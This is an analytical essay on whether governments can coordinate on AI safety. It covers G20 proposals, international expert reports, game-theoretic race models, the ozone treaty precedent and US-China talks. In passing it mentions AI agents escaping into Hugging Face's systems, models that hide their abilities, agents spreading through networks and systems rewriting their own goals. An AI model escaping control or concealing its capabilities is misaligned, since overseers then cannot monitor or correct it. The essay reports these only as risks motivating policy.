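Burnham also cited a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and said that the country's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that investigators have not established who carried out the attack, and that Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports. If the attackers were abroad, the case will be direct evidence of harm crossing a border. Similar counts from other G20 members would be even better evidence that the risk is shared.

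Burnham published no comparison of what each country would gain and lose. The comparison would probably be easiest for incident reports and independent checks, since these cost developers much less than a halt. Requiring humans to keep control could be very expensive if it stopped a company from automating its research, and the United States and China would then have to give up the most.

Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That wording is awkward for a compact that needs the agreement of China, whose national leaders are not popularly elected.

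In September, Burnham had recalled how the G20 set up small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The groups agreed on principles, and each country then put them into practice. The precedent is useful, but by 2008 banks were already failing in several countries at once, so governments could see the shared exposure in their own accounts. Advocates of an AI compact are asking governments to agree before a comparable disaster happens.

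### How the expert bodies are built

Most countries can't test frontier models themselves, and a government that doubts Britain's evidence may trust an international body more. According to Mila, the research institute Yoshua Bengio founded, the UN panel's chairs described its report as a common baseline that governments everywhere could use. Such a report's authority depends on who chose its authors and what they had to agree on.

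| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | An independent team writes it, with advisers whom over 30 countries and international organisations nominated | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | Research priorities, plus a general call for stronger incentives and accountability |
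| Disagreement | Writers decide which comments to accept, and no contributor or government has to share the conclusions | Members affirm a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point | Contributors report a high level of agreement |
| Main limit on scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | No military uses of AI | Technical safety research, with a companion report on managing AI agents |

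The government nominees to the International AI Safety Report give technical advice but have no veto. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 report. The interim edition two years earlier, Privitera and Besiroglu's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had listed an adviser from the US Department of Commerce. Many American researchers still worked on the 2026 report, so the lack of a US nominee affects its political standing more than its science.

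The Secretary-General proposed the UN panel's members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, so membership doesn't follow computing power. The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report includes conflicting findings from published research, such as the American and Danish job figures, but doesn't identify which members dissented from which conclusions.

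The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. Some critics still doubt the panel's independence. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who state in its title that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or company, and the panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund as its donors. These precautions are sensible, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether members keep their promise.

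The ban on discussing military AI is a larger limitation. Governments worry about slowing down partly because a rival might gain a military advantage. The ban prevents the panel from examining this risk, which is one of the main factors in whether joint restraint would benefit everyone.

Singapore convened the third group in May 2026. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make a narrower claim about shared benefits than the summits did. They argue that research on managing AI's risks is often "an area of mutual interest" and that sharing much of it puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

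This is probably the best-supported claim of mutual benefit in any of these texts. A better method for detecting a model that hides its abilities helps both American and Chinese developers, and neither has to slow down to use it. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, and a company may want to keep that research to itself. The high level of agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who think such research is unnecessary had little reason to attend.

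As with the British and OECD scenarios, some of the same people worked on all three reports, so the reports don't independently confirm one another. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN panel's report.

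None of these bodies works like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. That procedure is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. So a British negotiator can present the AI reports as evidence, but can't say that the American or Chinese government has already accepted their findings.

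### Unequal exposure and unequal blame

Critics of the phrase "shared risk" say it makes very different situations sound alike. The UN panel finds that the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, is disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and is less able to limit the damage. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The people this mistake endangers had no part in building the system and can't correct it.

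Many of these countries care more about getting AI than about restraining it. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and help with building capacity in its statement to the Geneva meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). That is a reasonable priority for a country where many people are still offline. Ministers who want such a country to support safety rules will probably have to offer something it values, as A did for C in the invented example. Training and equipment for testing AI would serve both aims, because a country that can test models can use them with more confidence and report what goes wrong.

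Saying that "humanity" faces a risk can also obscure who creates it, because a company's decision can then sound like a natural event. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and the UN panel points out that these firms decide when to release a model and which safeguards to use.

Climate negotiators dealt with a similar complaint in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under Principle 7, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Developed countries acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and the money and technology they have. Countries have argued ever since about how to divide these responsibilities, partly because the possible standards conflict. For example, China now emits the most carbon dioxide each year, but the United States has emitted more in total.

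Most of the responsibility for frontier AI falls on American companies and the US government, followed by their Chinese counterparts, whether it is assigned to those who create the danger, those who profit from it or those best able to reduce it. The UN panel reports $73 billion in annual revenue for five AI developers, and two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, earn about $72 billion of it.

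Other countries still have duties. A government that leaves its hospitals' computers unprotected, or tolerates gangs that use AI to defraud foreigners, adds to the harm. This is a good reason to assign specific duties to specific parties, as the Bletchley signatories began to do, rather than to say simply that everyone is responsible.

### What coordination costs

The United States has objected most strongly to international control, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", according to the Deccan Herald in November 2025. The G20 has since moved closer to the American position. In September 2026, under the American presidency, its members backed an approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The resulting text, in the G20 Research Group's *The AI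 Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Burnham is asking the same governments to add safety commitments about a year after they agreed to be cautious about new regulation.

An American official could reject a global regulator and still accept that harm crosses borders and that joint testing is worthwhile. The US government has set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give it up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, and its standards institute has agreements to test models from five companies. In September the government also joined Britain in an alliance on AI to protect critical infrastructure.

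Bengio and colleagues list several drawbacks of coordination that would apply under any American government. Coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, requires long negotiations and reduces flexibility.

Two papers suggest ways to limit these costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere", though governments have to deal with gaps that appear when companies build AI in one country and sell it in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with areas such as AI agents, cyber misuse and biosecurity. It also recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests, because the same model can pass or fail depending on which tests evaluators choose.

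Common tests would make national experiments more useful. If one country licenses frontier models and another relies on voluntary testing, nobody can tell which policy works better unless both measure dangerous capabilities and count incidents in the same way. A government that can't inspect the models its hospitals and banks depend on would also lose less sovereignty than others, because it has little control to give up. It might gain some control from Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise.

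Delay is harder to avoid. The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after Burnham's call. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in that year. According to The Straits Times, Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit before acting. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

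Broad principles are quicker to agree on than specific standards and need fewer amendments, but they may not oblige anyone to do anything. Almost any government could promise that humans will keep control of AI without changing any laws. A standard requiring developers to report a serious loss of control within a fixed number of hours would take longer to negotiate, but other countries could check whether a government was enforcing it.

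## Turning a shared risk into joint action

Governments can agree that they share a risk and still do little about it. Economists call a safer world a public good, because a country that contributed nothing to it benefits as much as one that contributed a great deal. Each government therefore has some reason to leave the work to others. The strength of that reason depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

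### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The classic illustration comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), which imagines a circular island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so whoever builds least determines how safe everyone is. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to international problems.

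If $e_i$ is country $i$'s effort, protection may depend on the total effort, $\sum_i e_i$, the weakest effort, $\min_i e_i$, or the largest, $\max_i e_i$. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 1. One more unit of effort from the third country doubles the protection in a weakest-link problem, raises it from 16 to 17 where the total counts, and adds nothing in a best-shot problem.

| What protection depends on | Older case | AI case | Usual obstacle |
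|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Securing the world's computer networks | Each country leaves the work to others |
| Weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping control of models that can copy themselves | One country can't or won't do its part |
| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a way to detect models that hide their abilities | Countries wait for someone else to pay, or the inventor keeps the method secret |

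AI safety includes problems of all these kinds, but the most dangerous failures look like weakest-link problems. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help people make a pathogen, other developers' precautions don't help much.

Countries have solved at least one weakest-link problem, smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after a vaccination campaign. Rich countries had good reason to support the campaign, because they could safely stop vaccinating their own people only when the virus had disappeared everywhere. The last countries to eliminate smallpox mostly lacked money and staff, which outsiders could supply. In frontier AI, the weakest link is more likely to be a rich company or state that doesn't want to slow down, and aid won't change that. Barrett has a separate category, mutual restraint, for problems that require countries to refrain from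 something they would like to do.

### Race or restrain

An invented game shows why restraint is difficult. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If either state races, there is also a probability $q$ of a catastrophe that lowers both payoffs by 20. This table gives the expected payoff for the state making the choice.

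| Choice | If the other state restrains | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | $3$ | $-20q$ |
| Race | $5-20q$ | $2-20q$ |

If the other state restrains, restraint is the better choice when $3>5-20q$, or when $q$ is above 10%. If the other state races, racing is always better by 2, because the danger exists either way. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium (neither state can do better by changing its choice alone) however large the danger is. When $q$ is above 10%, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

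Suppose the states disagree about the danger. One believes $q$ is 5%, so it expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, and it races. The other believes $q$ is 20% and would restrain if its rival did. But if it knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race, so it races too. Both states accept that a catastrophe would hit them equally, and both could honestly sign a declaration that the risk is shared. But their disagreement about its likelihood is enough to prevent joint restraint. They may disagree because they expect AI to develop at different speeds.

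Two states that agree on 20% still need to trust each other. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability $p$, restraint is better when

$$p>\frac{1}{10q}.$$

At a 20% danger, each state must be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint. At a 50% danger, 20% confidence is enough.

But even the sceptical state would gain from a deal that both sides kept. By its own estimate, mutual racing is worth 1 to it and mutual restraint is worth 3. It would still be tempted to break an agreement after signing, so the other state needs a way to detect cheating. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability $d$, early enough for the other state to catch up, which leaves the cheat with the payoff from mutual racing. Cheating is then worth $5-3d-20q$. The sceptical state keeps the agreement if $d$ is above one third. Even a state that saw no danger would keep it if $d$ were above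 two thirds, so good verification can make up for disagreement about the danger.

The game also assumes that a single racer creates the whole danger. If a second racer added as much danger as the first, the expected result of mutual racing would be $2-40q$. Each state could then reduce the danger by itself, so restraint would be the better choice when $q$ is above 10%, whatever the other state did. A government deciding whether to slow down alone should therefore ask how much of the danger its own developers add.

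### RAND's models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse a similar choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. In their model for RAND, exactly one of two countries develops AGI first. It receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost $c$, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance $x$ of being first, where $x$ is less than one half. Both countries will race if

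$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If the shared cost $c$ exceeds the left-hand side, mutual restraint also becomes stable. With invented values of 100 for being first, 40 for being second and a 20% chance that the slower country comes first, the left-hand side is $0.3\times60=18$, so mutual restraint is stable only if $c$ is above 18.

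Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with a probability $p$ in each round that AGI does not arrive. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each gets $C$ per round when both are cautious, and a country that accelerates alone gets $F$, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big]<C-F.$$

Suppose the shared cost $c$ is 10, so the term in square brackets is 8. If the chance $p$ that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round is 90%, caution must earn about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If $p$ is 50%, it must earn 8 more. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI seems distant, but only if caution earns more in the meantime. At present it probably doesn't, because companies earn more by releasing better models. If accelerating alone earned 1 more per round and $p$ were 90%, the shared cost would have to exceed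 27 rather than 18 before caution was stable.

The formula above describes countries that choose a pace and keep to it. Abraham and colleagues also examine a case in which both countries start cautiously but accelerate permanently if either one cheats. This threat can support cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the benefits of caution are large enough, and each country can see what the other is doing.

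They assume that both countries assess the benefits and dangers identically, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. The invented game suggests that such differences matter a great deal. They also note that the results would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one, or if the country that came second could benefit enough from the leader's work.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a bleaker model, in which mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation to prevent the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when the model includes shared risks that accumulate over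 time.

Repetition can help in the earlier RAND model but makes matters worse in Root's. Which model is the better guide depends largely on what each country could do to the other during the race, and that can't be determined from either model. In both, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile, but economic gains from cooperating may not be enough.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

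Experiments with real money have tested whether people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (*PNAS*, 2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and make nonbinding pledges.

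With these payoffs, it makes sense to contribute if the others do. A player's share of 150 chips is 15, which costs €6, and a player who withholds them when everyone else contributes loses €15. Most groups reached the threshold. Groups did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, since the average loss was still €15.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Groups typically contributed fewer than 100, so they had no chance of avoiding the loss. Within that range, one more chip raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. The chip costs its contributor €1 but is worth only about 20 cents to them, including the 5-cent payment, and €2 to the whole group. Players still proposed ambitious targets, but they contributed much less than they had pledged.

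Mengesha cites such experiments to support the proposed registry and writes that cooperation also collapses when the consequences are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg found a collapse only when the location of the threshold was uncertain. However, uncertainty about the consequences still matters if it makes the expected loss small.

In a 2008 experiment published in *PNAS*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues found that groups were more likely to prevent a shared loss when the loss was more probable. They gave each member of a six-person group €40 and set a target that required an average contribution of €20. If the group missed the target, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. In the 10% case, a player who contributed nothing had an expected loss of only €4,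 so contributing €20 made little sense. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely is in much the same position.

Later experiments have supported the finding about thresholds. In a 2014 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Under the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, one more chip is worth more than €1 to the player who contributes it only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

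Dannenberg and four colleagues found in 2015 that groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold, but did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Early, credible commitments helped groups cope with the uncertainty. These studies are extensions more than independent replications, because Dannenberg worked on all of them.

Nobody knows what level of capability would make AI catastrophic, or how likely each possible level is, so AI resembles the hardest version of the experiment. Research that narrows down where the danger begins may therefore help cooperation more than further research on how bad a catastrophe would be. Governments could also agree on an arbitrary limit, such as an amount of computing power, but agreeing on a target did not by itself stop the students from giving too little. Conditions for cooperation on AI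 are better in some respects, because only two states control most frontier development, they will deal with each other for decades, and they can attach penalties to an agreement, which the students could not.

### How the ozone treaties tightened

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before scientists understood the danger well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 it forecast a loss of only 2% to 4%.

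In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and sharing data but didn't limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third from earlier decades, which nobody had forecast. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Strong evidence that CFCs were the cause became public only weeks later.

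The Montreal Protocol required rich members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. It was also an early example of planned adaptation, because experts had to review the evidence at least every four years and members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. If members couldn't reach consensus, a large majority could bind the rest. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

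The Montreal Protocol used trade measures to give countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to limit exports to them and trade with them in products such as refrigerators. Once most of the market had joined, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. The Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small group had to bear the limits alone. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to cover these countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

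Industry could also see a way to adapt. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

The United States had an even stronger reason to agree. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) includes an official American estimate that the Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had made the cuts alone, so the largest consumer of CFCs didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. These figures depend on how officials valued lives saved far in the future, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the exact valuation hardly affects this conclusion.

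AI meets some of these conditions. As with CFCs, a few countries dominate production of advanced AI. An AI agreement could easily copy the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews and its procedure for tightening limits. Trade measures could also target advanced chips, because few firms can make them.

The Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to cooperate because they no longer applied to a country once it joined. But the United States currently uses its chip controls to keep its lead, and China cannot get them lifted by making a safety commitment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes further restrictions on China in November, including on chips in overseas data centres. China had placed few orders for the best chip it could legally buy, Nvidia's H200, while trying to develop its own. The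 more it succeeds, the less useful American chips will be as an incentive to join an agreement.

There is also no obvious substitute for the most capable AI models. People could keep their refrigerators after the CFC phase-out, but a company that gives up a more capable model loses the income from it. Better safeguards might partly solve this problem by letting developers sell the same abilities with less danger. The United States estimated that protecting the ozone layer would bring it more benefits than costs even if no other country joined, but no government has a similar estimate for AI. Ozone loss also took decades, which gave treaty members time to discover cheating and respond, whereas a state that secretly trained a more capable AI model might gain a lasting advantage within months.

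### American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. The United States proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, Presidents Donald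 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

It isn't clear how much has happened since. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November. But in early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the notification system as unclear.

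Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major.

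This promise would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell from outside whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation for an hour or approved it in a second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two countries clearly define which decisions humans must make.

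### Can shared danger overcome rivalry?

People who expect cooperation argue that both countries are exposed to AI accidents and neither can prevent all of them alone. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems make communication more important, although it worries that rivalry could overshadow the talks. There is some support for this view in the RAND models, where restraint is stable if the shared harm is large enough. Enemies have also sometimes limited dangerous technologies, as they did with nuclear arms control and the ban on biological weapons. But the biological weapons ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons programme after joining it.

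Sceptics think rivalry will prevent countries from acting on the danger they share. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A social media account with links to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their outputs, an accusation China called groundless. These suspicions would make inspections difficult, because an inspector who can check what a developer is training may also learn how to copy it.

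Suppose a state in the invented game gets −5 instead of 0 if it restrains while its rival races, perhaps because it fears military domination. At a 20% danger, it then needs to be about 78% confident that its rival will restrain, up from 50%, although neither side's estimate of the danger has changed. Leaders who describe falling behind as a disaster therefore make restraint harder, even if they are sincere about AI safety.

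Recent events fit the sceptics' view of restraint fairly well. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and they called for a wider slowdown. Early commitments like these helped groups in the threshold experiments, but senior Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", though he supported restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Trump has repeated the American objection to "globalist regulation". For now, an agreement to slow frontier development looks unlikely.

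Incident alerts are more promising because neither country has to slow down, and a warning about an AI agent spreading through computer networks is useful even to a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Alerts could also give the two governments some of the same evidence, which might bring their estimates of the danger closer together. The Korea Times article recommends that each side aim to know enough about the other's fears and safety work to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. But a country may hide an incident that reveals a vulnerability or embarrasses a leading company.

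Governments that want an alert system need staff who can run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that fragmented bureaucracies can prevent cooperation even when leaders support it. It warns that unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that China and the United States should start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Officials could begin that work before Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
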